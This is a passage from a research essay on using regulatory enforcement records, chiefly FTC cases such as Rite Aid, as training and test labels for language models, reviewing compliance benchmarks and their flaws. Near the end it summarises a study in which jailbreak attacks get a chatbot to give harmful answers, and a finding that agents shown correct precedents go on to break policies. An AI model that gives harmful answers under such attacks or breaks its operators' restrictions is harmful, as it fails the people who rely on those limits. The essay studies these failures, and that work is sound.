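If the rates of pursuit are known, as in the invented example, the bias is easy to remove. Counting each false-claims case as 10 violations and each system-harm case as 100 brings both totals back to 200. Real rates are much harder to find. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a definite answer from selective labels only by assuming that the recorded facts account for the selection and that every kind of case has some real chance of getting a label. When decision-makers act on unrecorded facts, it gives only a range of answers, and only for some ways of measuring error.

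Weights also magnify mistakes. Guessing that enforcers pursue 2% of system harms instead of 1% would cut the estimated number of violations from 200 to 100. The estimate also depends on chance. If enforcers pursue 1% of system harms, there is a 13% probability that 200 such harms produce no case, and the estimate would then be zero whatever the weight.

Researchers could estimate the share of violations that enforcers pursue by finding a type of conduct that is always unlawful and counting how much of it enforcers pursued. For example, they could list sellers who guaranteed an income from AI-run shops and check how many the FTC sued. But Bekker and Davis warn that the rate may be lower for other violations. Applying the 10% rate for false claims to all 22 cases in the example would give 220 violations, when the true number is 400.

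Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers settings where people are assigned to decision-makers roughly at random, so someone left unlabeled by one decision-maker might have received a label from another. This could work for judges who share a pool of defendants. It is less promising for regulators, because companies do not come before the FTC, Texas or Italy's Garante at random, and each authority applies different law.

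Some methods find the unlabelled examples that least resemble any known violation, called reliable negatives, and treat them as lawful. This would be dangerous with enforcement data. Before the first case over an AI agent's break-in, such an incident would look unlike every labelled violation, so the method might treat it as a clear example of lawful behaviour.

Closing letters are a better source of negative examples. The FTC sometimes publishes one when it ends an investigation without bringing charges, which at least shows that the agency examined the conduct. But it can end an investigation because the company fixed the problem or because staff had more urgent work, and neither reason makes the conduct lawful. Researchers would need to know why each investigation ended. They would also need letters from all closed investigations or a fair sample of them, because otherwise the FTC's choice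 of which letters to publish would introduce another bias.

The most practical correction may be to ask experts about incidents that nobody pursued. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing labels where experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related approach in simulations where, as at a child-maltreatment hotline, outcomes were visible only for cases that someone had chosen to look into. Combining experts' decisions with the observed outcomes worked best in every setting except the one where the method was known to fail.

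For AI harms, researchers could draw 100 unpursued incidents at random from a repository and ask several consumer protection lawyers to judge separately whether each one was unlawful. If the lawyers judged half of them unlawful, the margin of error from sampling would be about 10 percentage points. Researchers would learn more about unpursued conduct from this sample than from a much larger collection of past cases.

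The lawyers would need better facts than a news article usually provides, especially about how many people the conduct hurt and whether those people could have avoided it. If the lawyers all learned the same habits at the same agency, they might also agree and be wrong. Their answers would be opinions about the law, so the dataset should label them differently from the outcomes of real cases. Where the lawyers disagree, as the commissioners did over Rytr, the dataset should record the disagreement instead of forcing a single answer.

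## What can be drawn from the reasons given in a single case

A lawyer judging an incident that no enforcer pursued will usually look for a similar case and read why the agency objected. One case can be enough, because the complaint gives the agency's reasons. Rite Aid was banned from using facial recognition for five years, partly because it never measured how often its system was wrong. That reason could apply equally to a business with no shops or cameras.

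An AI developer could try to use the reasons in the same way, by turning them into training examples. The value of those examples would depend on how much authority the FTC's reasons have and how much the writer has to add.

### Settlements as a common law of privacy

Judges develop common law case by case, deciding new disputes consistently with old ones. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that the FTC's privacy settlements work in much the same way, although judges have had almost no part in them. All but six of the 154 complaints they reviewed had an accompanying settlement, and only one FTC privacy case had produced a judicial opinion.

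Their argument rests on how people use the settlements. The FTC publishes each complaint and order, and its later cases closely follow its earlier ones. Toby Levin, a former senior attorney at the agency, told them that internal memoranda proposing a new case typically cited earlier complaints and consent orders as precedent. Lawyers for companies do the same when they negotiate with the agency or advise clients. Many state consumer protection laws also refer to the FTC's interpretations, so its reasoning can affect cases that others bring under those laws. Joel Winston, another former official, said the agency can pursue only a small fraction of violators and therefore designs cases to send a message to similar companies.

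The law firms that presented the Rite Aid order to clients as a roadmap were reading it this way. Baker Botts' *FTC Order Settling AI Bias Claim Outlines Some Baseline Best Practices* gives similar advice but notes that FTC orders bind only the company concerned.

### Objections to treating settlements as law

Solove and Hartzog concede that a consent order is legally a contract and that nothing strictly requires the FTC to be consistent. When the FTC settled with the website GeoCities in 1999, Commissioner Swindle wrote a separate statement to stress that violations by one site did not imply violations by others.

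The way companies reach settlements is a more serious problem. Chris Wolf, a privacy lawyer, told Solove and Hartzog that companies follow settlements much as they would follow court decisions. He also said that companies often settle to avoid publicity, even when they might have won. Most pay nothing under the settlement, so fighting would save them little money. Solove and Hartzog also see a risk that the FTC could set rules for large companies by pressing small ones that cannot afford to resist.

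The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* argues that the FTC's process differs so much from ordinary litigation that the resulting rules probably differ from those courts would have developed. The legal scholar Michael Scott complained that the FTC's data security cases were "seemingly filed at random" and gave companies little guidance on how to avoid the next one. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* recommends that the agency move closer to a true common-law approach. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023), thinks Congress should write some of the rules into law because the FTC "can only take it case by case".

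Solove and Hartzog answer Scott's complaint well, because they found hardly any inconsistencies between settlements. But their evidence mostly shows that a settlement is a good guide to what the FTC will object to next, at least while its commissioners hold similar views. The withdrawal of the Rytr order illustrates that limit. The evidence doesn't show that a court would agree with the FTC. The settlements may even be consistent partly because nobody contested the FTC's arguments.

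### Analogy and distinguishing

A lawyer reasoning by analogy works out why an earlier case came out as it did and checks whether the same reasons apply to the new facts. In the Rite Aid complaint, the reasons are that the company took too little care over its system, which made false alerts more likely, and that employees acted on those alerts, harming innocent customers.

Suppose a hospital uses face matching to keep out people it has banned for violence, and has never tested the system. A false alert could lead a guard to turn away a patient's husband. The analogy to the pharmacy chain's case is strong because every step from the untested system to the harm is present, even though the businesses differ and the hospital is screening for violence rather than shoplifting.

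Suppose a theme park uses a system as untested as Rite Aid's to recognise season-ticket holders at the gate, and staff ask anyone it fails to recognise for a card. A mistake delays the visitor by a minute. A lawyer for the park would distinguish Rite Aid, which means pointing to a difference that removes a reason for the earlier result. The difference here is that errors don't lead staff to accuse anyone or turn anyone away.

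A learner given only the outcome of the Rite Aid case would have no basis for treating the hospital and the park differently, because both use an untested system to match faces.

Some differences strengthen the analogy. If the hospital's doors locked automatically after an alert, with no guard to compare the two pictures, visitors could face a greater risk than Rite Aid's customers did.

### Turning the complaint into pairs

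An annotator, the person who writes and labels the training examples, could start with a short description of Rite Aid's conduct that includes all five alleged failures. They would label it "the FTC alleged that this was unfair, and the company settled", then copy the description and change one fact.

In the pair on accuracy testing, the first version would describe a chain that expands face matching to hundreds of shops without ever measuring false alerts. In the second version, the chain measures false alerts during its pilot and corrects the problems it finds before expanding, but the photos are still blurry and the staff still untrained. In the pair on image quality, the first chain uploads any picture it has, and the second rejects pictures that break its own rules. The FTC complaint directly supports this pair, because a vendor had warned Rite Aid that "[w]ithout good quality photos,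 an enrollment is not useful."

In both pairs, the complaint supports judging the second version better, but not labelling it "lawful". The FTC charged the five failures together, and a chain that corrected one of them would still have the other four. Even a chain that corrected all five might not be lawful, because the FTC introduced its list with "[a]mong other things".

Preference training needs only a judgement of which version is better. With five facts that can each be good or bad, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible chains. The complaint describes only the chain with all five failures, and supports five comparisons between it and a chain that corrected one failure. If correcting a failure always helps, whatever else the company does, the annotator can write 80 pairs, since each of the five facts can change while the other four take any of 16 combinations. The annotator should mark the other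 75 pairs as dependent on that assumption.

The assumption is not always safe. A chain that tests its system, learns that half the alerts are false and changes nothing may be in a worse legal position than one that never tested. The FTC cited Rite Aid's knowledge of its false matches as one of its grounds for seeking a court order. So in the second version of the accuracy pair, the chain has to correct the problems as well as test for them. This changes two facts, but a pair that changed only the testing could teach a model that measuring errors is enough.

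A model trained only on these pairs might also learn to recommend the less bad of two bad plans. The annotator could add a third option, leaving the system off until the company can control the risks, and rank it above both. The FTC order supports this ranking for Rite Aid, because it required the company to stop using any such system whose risks it could not control. But the order was a remedy for one company's alleged conduct, and it may demand more than Section 5 requires of a company that has done nothing wrong.

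### Moving the pairs to a fraud agent

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to review refund claims. The agent compares each claim with a file of earlier fraud reports and flags suspicious customers. An employee looks at each flag and decides whether to freeze the account. The retailer uses no photographs, voices or other biometric information.

The FTC order would not cover such an agent even if Rite Aid had used it, because its rules on automated systems apply only to biometric ones. The annotator therefore has to rely on the reasoning behind the charge, and each difference from face matching requires a further judgement.

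| Alleged failure | Improved version for face matching | Improved version for the fraud agent | What the annotator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment of risks | The chain considers what a false alert could do to a customer | The retailer considers what a wrongly frozen account could do to a customer | A frozen account is a comparable harm |
| No test of accuracy | The chain measures false alerts in a pilot and corrects the causes | The retailer investigates a sample of flags and corrects the causes of errors | Investigators can tell fraud from honest claims |
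| Poor images | The chain rejects blurry photos | The retailer removes unconfirmed reports of fraud from the file | An unconfirmed report is like a blurry photo |
| Little training or oversight | Staff learn how to compare faces and when alerts go wrong | Employees learn how to check the evidence and when flags go wrong | A trained employee will overrule bad flags |
| No monitoring | The chain records outcomes and removes photos that keep causing errors | The retailer records outcomes and removes reports that keep causing errors | Customers' appeals reveal enough of the errors |

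Some rows carry over better than others. The complaint's evidence on monitoring includes a photo from Norfolk, Virginia, that stayed in the database even though employees had marked more than 100 of its matches as bad. A fraud report that repeatedly leads to wrongly frozen accounts is a close parallel. The third row carries over less well, because a blurry photo makes the software more likely to pick the wrong person, while an unconfirmed report may identify the right person and be wrong about what she did.

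The annotator must then check the three conditions for unfairness. A frozen account can cost a customer money, so substantial injury may be easier to show than it would be for someone who was embarrassed in a shop. The other two conditions are harder. Rite Aid's customers did not know about the system, which seems a good reason to think they could not avoid the injury. The retailer's customers find out when it refuses a refund, and they may be able to appeal. But the FTC asserted that Rite Aid's customers could not reasonably avoid the injury without explaining why, so any explanation based on secrecy is the annotator's own. The FTC also weighed the benefits in a single sentence, so the complaint gives detailed reasons only on substantial injury.

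For each pair, the dataset should therefore record which words come from the complaint, which comparison the FTC's reasons support, and what the annotator assumed. The case directly supports the claim that testing face matching is better than not testing it. It supports the same claim about a fraud agent only by analogy, though the analogy is strong. It does not support the claim that a retailer that tests its fraud agent acts lawfully.

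### Unfairness as a calculation

*Algorithmic UDAP* uses a simulated lender to show how much the legal standard leaves open. Gillis and colleagues compared their formal test of unfairness with one for disparate impact, the older basis for discrimination claims against lenders. In a disparate-impact case, the person suing must first show a disparity between groups. The lender can then give a business justification, but still loses if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

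The researchers used three public datasets. One, from the 1994 US census, records whether people earned more than $50,000. Another records whether German borrowers were good credit risks, and the third records whether lenders approved mortgage applications in the Boston area. For each dataset they trained many models, some with techniques that reduce disparities, and kept between 250 and 464 that were reasonably accurate. They measured each model's accuracy and the gap between how often it made favourable predictions for one group and for another. The groups were men and women in the German data, and white and non-white people in the other two.

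They then chose one model as the lender's current one and asked which of the others would count as an acceptable replacement. If there is one, the lender may have to give up its current model. For disparate impact, a replacement had to have a smaller gap and lose no more than a set amount of accuracy, at most 2 percentage points. For unfairness, the loss could be larger if the gap shrank enough:

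accuracy lost ≤ c × reduction in the gap.

The number c is the most accuracy, in points, that a replacement may lose for each point by which it narrows the gap. With c = 1, a replacement must narrow the gap by at least one point for each point of accuracy it loses. With c = 0.25, it must narrow the gap by at least four. A replacement that loses 2 points of accuracy and narrows the gap by 5 passes when c is 1 or 0.5 but fails when c is 0.25.

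The two tests often disagreed about the models that the researchers picked out as illustrations:

| Data | Replacement model | Disparate impact | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | B | Accepted only at the most lenient limit | Accepted with c at 1 or 0.5 |
| Census income | C | Accepted at lenient limits | Rejected at every c tried |
| German credit | C | Rejected at every limit tried | Accepted at every c tried |
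| Boston mortgages | B | Accepted | Rejected at every c tried |
| Boston mortgages | C | Rejected | Accepted at two values of c |

In the census data, Model C narrowed the gap by only 0.75 points and lost up to 1 point of accuracy. It could pass under disparate impact because the loss was small, but it failed the unfairness test because the gain was too small to justify even that loss. In the German data, some models almost closed the gap but lost about 4.5 points of accuracy, which exceeded every limit the researchers tried for disparate impact.

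The simulation can't show how often the two tests would disagree about real lenders. The researchers chose the current models afterwards, for illustration, and only the mortgage data records actual lending decisions. They also measured injury as a gap between groups, which makes unfairness seem closer to disparate impact than it has to be. A lender that wrongly rejected equal shares of men and women would show no gap but could still injure both. The Rite Aid charge concerned that kind of injury, since it covered false matches of anyone.

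### Where the standard does not settle the label

The simulation shows which choices an annotator would have to make without help from the law. The first is how much injury counts as substantial. For the German data, Gillis and colleagues tried thresholds of 10% and 15%. The lender's current model fell between them, so if disparate impact began at 10% and unfairness at 15%, it would face scrutiny for disparate impact but not for unfairness. They note that the order could also be reversed, because a gap too small for disparate impact might still seriously injure a few people.

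Gillis and colleagues did not simulate avoidability. A manual of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US financial regulator, once stated that consumers cannot reasonably avoid discrimination, which would settle the point for biased lending. But a federal court set aside the relevant part of the manual in 2023, and the Bureau gave up its appeal in 2025. They think one can still argue that people cannot avoid a biased algorithm, since they cannot change their race and rarely know how the system works. That argument doesn't cover some of the fraud agent's mistakes, such as a wrong flag that the customer could correct with a receipt.

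Balancing depends on c and on which benefits count. Gillis and colleagues counted only accuracy. They warn that if a company could also count all the efficiency gains from using AI, a wide range of harmful practices would pass the test.

The fraud agent raises the same problem. Suppose that in a typical month it catches 90 fraudulent claims and leads employees to freeze 40 honest customers' accounts. A more cautious setting would catch 80 and lead to 10 wrongful freezes. The retailer would miss 10 more frauds but spare 30 honest customers, so the change is worthwhile if one wrongful freeze matters more than a third as much as one missed fraud. Neither Section 5 nor the Rite Aid complaint specifies how to weigh the two errors, so an annotator who labelled the current setting "unfair" would be relying on their own weighting.

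Other comparisons don't need a weight. If a third setting caught 90 frauds and led to only 10 wrongful freezes at no extra cost, it would clearly be better than the current one. Likewise, one of the replacement models in the mortgage data had higher accuracy and a smaller gap than the lender's current model. An annotator can label such pairs with confidence and mark the rest "unsettled", noting the range of weights for which each answer would be right.

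### One reasoned case against many outcomes

The five failures also allow a rough count of how much one case leaves for later cases to settle. A chain could have any combination of the five, which makes 32 possible chains. Suppose a rule must classify each one as lawful or unlawful, and correcting a failure never makes a lawful chain unlawful. There are 7,581 such rules. Even if the Rite Aid charge, which alleged all five failures, was right in law, it excludes only the rule under which every chain is lawful.

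Ten more cases against companies with all five failures would not exclude any more rules. But if a company were found liable when its only failure was not testing, just 168 rules would remain, because that case would decide all 16 combinations in which a company did not test. A case near the line can therefore exclude more rules than any number of cases far from it. The previous section gave a reason to expect few such cases: close disputes are the least likely to settle.

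Stated reasons also help by identifying the facts that matter. A list of outcomes might record that a defendant was a pharmacy, used two vendors, had hundreds of shops and never tested its software. From one case, or even several similar ones, a learner could not tell which of these facts led to the charge. The complaint narrows them to a short list. Experiments would have to show whether a model trained on outcomes paired with reasons learns the reasons or only the wording that goes with them.

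A single case can mislead readers who mistake a routine feature for a judgement on its facts. The FTC's order against Rite Aid lasts for twenty years, but Solove and Hartzog found the same term in 86 of the 154 orders they analysed. The length is therefore little evidence that the FTC considered the conduct exceptionally bad, and a reader would have to look at many orders to know that.

An annotator who wrote all 80 pairs for face matching and 80 more for the fraud agent would have 160 training examples, all based on the untested reasons in one settlement. If a court rejected the FTC's theory, or the Commission withdrew the order as it did with Rytr, the developer would have to reconsider all 160. The annotator should therefore label each pair with the case it came from, and nobody should count the pairs as 160 separate pieces of evidence about what the law requires.

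## Experiments with models trained or tested on enforcement records

Recent experiments on how language models judge cases and learn from them use far more material than the few AI cases, because they add other areas of law, company policies and invented scenarios. They could test three abilities:

- Predicting a verdict: the model reads a description of some conduct and answers whether an enforcer would find it unlawful.
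- Recognising a new kind of harm: the model picks out harmful conduct before any enforcer has acted against conduct of that kind.
- Acting lawfully: an agent avoids an unlawful step while it carries out a task, although nobody has asked it for a verdict.

A model can have the first ability without the other two. For example, an agent might condemn untested face matching in a quiz but still install it for a shopkeeper who asks.

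### A hundred thousand cases from the web

In *OmniCompliance-100K*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to collect real cases on a large scale. They started with 74 regulations and policies, from the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) to GitHub's terms, and divided them into 12,985 rules. For each rule, a web-search agent running on Grok-4.1 looked for eight to ten real examples. It summarised the examples and discarded those that didn't fit the rule, which left 106,009 cases.

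The agent also assigned the labels. It was told to mark an example "VIOLATES" if it showed a breach or failure, and "COMPLIES" if it showed adherence or best practice. It could use ordinary industry practice as well as fines and investigations, and if it found no exact match, it was told to look for "closely analogous" examples. A label therefore need not come from any authority. The collection contains 40,385 examples of permitted conduct and 65,624 of prohibited conduct, whereas FTC records contain almost no confirmed lawful examples. But many of the permitted examples may reflect only the agent's opinion.

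Three language models scored each case for relevance to its rule, and three doctoral students in computational linguistics did the same for a sample of 2,220. The students' scores averaged 92%. The scores measured only relevance, so a case with the wrong label could still get full marks.

### How many of the cases are about AI law?

The EU AI Act accounts for 11,205 cases, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, accounts for 1,501. Together, these cases make up 12% of the collection. China's interim rules on generative AI would add another 893 cases.

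Hu and colleagues do not report how many of these cases record a real enforcement outcome. They print two AI-law cases as examples, and neither records one. The first concerns ROBORDER, an EU-funded project that developed AI for border surveillance between 2017 and 2020. The agent labelled it compliant with a ban in the AI Act, which dates from 2024. The second concerns Mistral AI, which released a model in late 2023 with few details about its safety. The agent labelled this a violation of SB 53, which did not exist until almost two years later. The passage presented as the rule Mistral broke only explains why the law was needed, and the only recorded outcome is that other people ran their own evaluations.

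Few of the AI-law cases are likely to record enforcement of those laws. The dataset has about nine cases per rule for the AI Act and SB 53, about the same as for the GDPR, which authorities have enforced since 2018. The agent had to return eight to ten examples for every rule, so the totals mostly reflect its instructions. The European AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, months after the dataset appeared. Some of the AI-law cases may record fines under older laws, but finding out how many would require reading them.

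Even a real outcome may concern a different rule from the one it is paired with. The collection pairs the Dutch bank ING's €775 million settlement of 2018 with a passage from a 2024 EU directive. The settlement is good evidence that ING broke the law at the time, but no authority found that it had broken this directive.

### High scores from small models

Hu and colleagues then asked a range of models whether the conduct in each case was permitted or prohibited. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which gives the two labels equal weight so that a model can't do well by always choosing the more common one.

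The best model, GLM-4.5, averaged 94% on major laws and 90% on company policies. Qwen2.5-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, averaged 89%, ahead of Grok-4.1 at 86%. Grok-4.1 had assigned the labels itself when it could read about the outcomes, but it could not reproduce all of them from the descriptions. Two models built to filter unsafe content scored much lower, with WildGuard at 38% and Llama Guard at 28%. The researchers broke down results by chapter for four models, and all four scored below 80% on the AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

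A small model does surprisingly well at a task that should require legal judgement. It may have learned a lot of law, or the descriptions may make the answers easy to guess.

### Changing the rule and keeping the case

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by changing the rule while keeping the case the same. They sampled up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas of OmniCompliance-100K and gave them to five models released in 2024. In each prompt, they included a rule and a scenario and asked for a verdict of "Compliant" or "Non-compliant".

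The researchers then repeated the test with the rule deleted, with it replaced by a rule from another area, and with "must" or "shall" changed to "must not" or "shall not". They could make the last change in only about a quarter of the cases, because the other rules contained neither word. They collected 64,485 outputs in total.

Their measure is output compliance sensitivity, or OCS. For a case d, a rule R and a changed rule R′, let V be the model's verdict. Then

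OCS = 1 if V(d, R) ≠ V(d, R′), and 0 otherwise.

The average over many cases is the share of verdicts that changed.

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated | Pooled OCS | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.052 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.094 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 90.9% | 87.5% |
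| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 51.1% | 50.0% |

A pooled score of 0.094 means about 9% of verdicts changed, and 0.013 means about 1% did. Llama Guard had the lowest score, but it answered "compliant" almost every time and was barely more accurate than chance. The other four models' scores are more informative because those models were right about nine times in ten. Two of the four were slightly more accurate without the rule.

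The four general-purpose models changed between 8% and 12% of their verdicts after a rule swap, far fewer than a careful reader would. Suppose a hospital sends patient records to an advertiser, and the prompt replaces the health privacy rule with one on cryptocurrency. The hospital hasn't broken the cryptocurrency rule, so a careful reader would probably change the verdict to "compliant". About half of the sampled cases are violations, so that reader would change roughly half of the verdicts.

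### Why the verdicts hardly moved

The low scores do not prove that the models ignore law, because a model that learned about health privacy during its original training could recognise the hospital's violation without being shown the rule. Relying on memory is useful for an agent at work but dangerous when the rule has changed. The results for SB 53, the AI law in the sample, fit this explanation. All five models are older than SB 53, and their verdicts were most sensitive to the rule on that law, with an average OCS of 0.138. But the difference is small, and Sadhu and colleagues did not test the explanation.

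The prompts also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so some may have left out important words. OCS counts any changed verdict, whether or not the new rule required the change.

Each general-purpose model got between 94 and 187 of the 3,946 cases right with the rule and wrong without it. When the researchers selected these cases and swapped in a different rule, 73% to 78% of the verdicts changed. They take this as a sign that models follow the rule when it decides the outcome. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had selected cases where removing the right rule changed the verdict, and swapping the rule also removes the right one. Only one model changed its verdicts significantly more often than its general habits of answering would predict.

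Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict did not significantly improve any of them, and one became less accurate on the cases the prompt was meant to help.

Results on other material were better. On ContractNLI, which asks whether an extract from a contract supports or contradicts a statement, Llama-3.3-70B had an OCS of 0.318 and was right 79% of the time. Its low score on OmniCompliance-100K is therefore partly due to the dataset itself.

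### What the wording gives away

A few months earlier, the same group had measured how much the wording of a case reveals its outcome. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) removed the outcome from each OmniCompliance case and trained a simple program that only counts words. Given one violation and one lawful case, the program would rank them correctly about 90% of the time, or 93% if it never received the rule. A sentiment measure they had fitted to film reviews scored 91%. Hu and colleagues had told their agent to describe cases neutrally, but the agent knew how each case ended, and its descriptions of violations evidently still sounded negative.

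To rule out such clues, the group built a test in which neither the rule nor the scenario reveals the answer on its own. For example, it could use two rules, "delete records within 90 days" and "keep records for at least 90 days", and two companies, one that kept its records for 400 days and one that deleted them after 30. Each company breaks one rule and obeys the other. Counting words doesn't help, because every rule and every scenario appears once with a violation and once with compliance.

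A model that guesses gets all four combinations in a set right 6% of the time. The fast detectors did no better, except for some that the researchers retrained on this test. The best of those reached 11%. A general-purpose language model that had to answer in a single word got none of the sets right. When the researchers let the same model reason step by step, it got about three quarters of a sample of 40 sets right.

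That result limits what *Verdict Without the Rule* can show about newer systems. Its models had to give a one-word verdict, and a model that reasons first might rely more on the rule. But on OmniCompliance-100K, even a model that reasoned perfectly would be hard to tell apart from one that reacted to unpleasant words.

### Invented cases and a jury of models

Nguyen, Pham and Sun (2025), in *AUTOLAW*, generated cases instead of collecting them. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 scenarios involving violations of five Singapore regulations, on alcohol, parking, chewing gum, trains and smoking. Models spotted at least three quarters of these violations. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the scenarios repeatedly to make the violations harder to notice, which produced 3,150 versions. In one, a commuter discreetly takes a quick bite of a sandwich on a train. The four models they tested caught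 between 3% and 52% of the violations in these versions.

AutoLaw uses the invented cases as precedents for a jury. Each of the 21 potential jurors is a language model in the role of judge, lawyer or prosecutor. For each new scenario, the system finds the most similar invented case, picks the jurors that handled that case best, shows them that case as an example and takes a majority vote.

| Test set | Violations found by randomly chosen jurors | Violations found by AutoLaw |
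|---|---|---|
| Invented Singapore scenarios | 63–78% | 83–90% |
| Unfair terms in online contracts | 65–81% | 84–89% |
| Cases from Singapore newspapers | 86–93% | 98–100% |

On the invented scenarios, AutoLaw scored between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than random jurors. But these scores measure only the share of violations found, so a jury that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. AutoLaw pushes its jurors towards "yes", since every example it shows them is a violation and it selects them for having recognised one. Without a matching set of lawful scenarios, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to answer "yes".

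The newspaper cases are real but easy. Nguyen and colleagues note that the violation is often explicit and many descriptions mention the fine. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 42 cases, so the difference between 98% and 100% would be a single case.

### Training on cases, and testing on something new

A model could learn more from cases than from a list of rules if the cases show how a rule applies in context. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B on reasoning from detailed safety rules and another on reasoning from a short rule with illustrative cases, then tried to trick each version into giving harmful answers. One type of attack worked 44% of the time on the original model, 38% after training on the detailed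 rules and 30% after training on cases. Reinforcement learning with the cases lowered the rate to 20% without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

The gains were much smaller for a second model, against which the same attack still succeeded 76% of the time after the full treatment. The "precedents" are only an analogy, because the cases are examples of harmful requests and no court or regulator decided them. The researchers also did not test whether the model would recognise a category of harm left out of its training.

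*Safety Compliance* (2025), an earlier paper by members of the OmniCompliance group, is more closely tied to law. It presents a model that links existing examples of unsafe requests to the EU AI Act and the GDPR, then writes new cases from them. Three doctoral students gave the new cases scores above 95% for alignment, coherence and relevance. As with OmniCompliance-100K, those scores don't show that a regulator would agree with the verdicts.

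*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* includes two tests of the researchers' own detector on unfamiliar material. The detector compares a model's internal activity on a new text with its activity on a few labelled examples. On OmniCompliance-100K, it ranked cases under unfamiliar rules about as well as the rest. But the wording gives away the answer in those cases too, so the result doesn't show that the detector recognises new violations. In the harder test, the researchers calibrated the detector on ten datasets and tried it on an eleventh. It ranked pairs correctly 73% of the time on average, the same as counting words. When they left out every dataset about regulatory compliance, or every dataset about unsafe content, and tested on the missing group, the detector did no better than guessing.

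Agents may need a different kind of test, because precedents can affect what they do next. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that after an agent had correctly acted on an item whose restriction no longer applied, it was more likely to act on a similar item that was still restricted. If legal precedents have a similar effect, an agent that had rightly helped a patient edit her own review might be more likely to fabricate one for the dentist.

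### Which ability did each experiment measure?

| Work | Predicting a verdict | Recognising a new kind of harm | Acting lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Partly; a search agent assigned the labels | No | No |
| *Verdict Without the Rule* | Partly; tested whether verdicts depend on the rule | No | No |
| *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* | Partly; used the same labels and others | Unfamiliar rules and datasets only | No |
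| Nguyen and colleagues | Partly; mostly invented violations | No | No |
| Jin and colleagues | No | No | Refusals in chat only |
| *Safety Compliance* | Partly; matched invented cases to laws | No | No |
| Tian and colleagues | No | No | Yes, but under workplace rules |

"Partly" is a generous rating in the first column, because a strict test of predicting an enforcer's verdict would use only conduct that an enforcer had examined and score the model against that enforcer's decision. The second column is nearly empty, although it matters most for first-of-their-kind cases.

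### The missing experiment

Researchers could fill that column by training a model on cases from before a cut-off date and testing it on later cases that were the first of their kind. With a cut-off of 1 December 2023, the training set could include Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, Kurbo and iTutorGroup. The test would ask about a pharmacy chain that uses untested software to match shoppers' faces, without mentioning that the FTC took Rite Aid to court less than three weeks after the cut-off.

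The model's original training is the biggest obstacle. Most language models learn from vast amounts of web text before anyone shows them a labelled case, and if that text runs to 2025, it probably mentions the Rite Aid case many times. The researchers therefore need a model whose original training text also ends before the cut-off. Dates on web pages don't guarantee this, because a page dated 2021 may include text added in 2024.

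Researchers could check whether a model has already read about a case by asking it which company the description fits, or by giving it half a sentence from the complaint to finish. If it succeeds, the case is useless as a test. The model may still have read about the case even if it fails, so changing names, places and other details would also help. A sharp drop in accuracy between cases from just before the model's training cutoff and cases from just after would also suggest that the earlier success came from memory.

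A model may also have read criticism of face matching from years before the FTC acted. That would be a legitimate way to anticipate a case, but the credit would belong to the critics rather than to the enforcement labels. To separate the two, researchers could compare four copies of the same model:

- one with no further training;
- one trained on the statute and the FTC's policy statements;
- one trained on the earlier cases with their correct labels and reasons;
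- one trained on the same cases with the labels and reasons shuffled.

All four would start with the same knowledge from the web. If the third did better than the fourth, the content of the labels must have helped, not just practice at reading legal documents.

Each unlawful example would need a lawful or clearly better counterpart, as in the pairs based on the Rite Aid complaint. Otherwise a model could get full marks by condemning everything, as in the AutoLaw tests. The descriptions should come from someone who doesn't know the outcome, or from documents written before the case. If a program that only counts words can still tell which example in each pair is the unlawful one, the researchers should rewrite the pairs.

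OmniCompliance-100K would need a lot of work before anyone could use it this way. Its agent did not record a separate date for each case, and it could see the outcomes when it wrote the descriptions.

A harder problem is that there are so few test cases. Of the eight kinds of harm whose waits appear earlier, only three had their first case after 1 December 2023 and have since reached an outcome: false face matches, AI-written reviews and sexual deepfakes. A model that guessed at random would get all three pairs right one time in eight. The right answer for the AI-written reviews case, Rytr, also depends on which Commission the model is supposed to predict.

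Comparing two copies of a model takes even more cases. If the copies were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to be right on any pair where they disagreed. The copy trained on correct labels would have to be right on at least five such pairs, and the other copy on none, before chance became an unlikely explanation (0.5⁵ is about 3%). Researchers could reach that number by adding first-of-kind cases from other areas, such as the 154 privacy complaints that Solove and Hartzog reviewed, and by repeating the experiment with several cut-off dates. However, an earlier cut-off leaves fewer capable models whose training text ends before it.

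Even a good result would show only that the model can predict which new harms enforcers pursue, since enforcers also chose the test cases. Adding incidents that nobody pursued, labelled by lawyers, would bring the test closer to measuring whether the model recognises harm itself.

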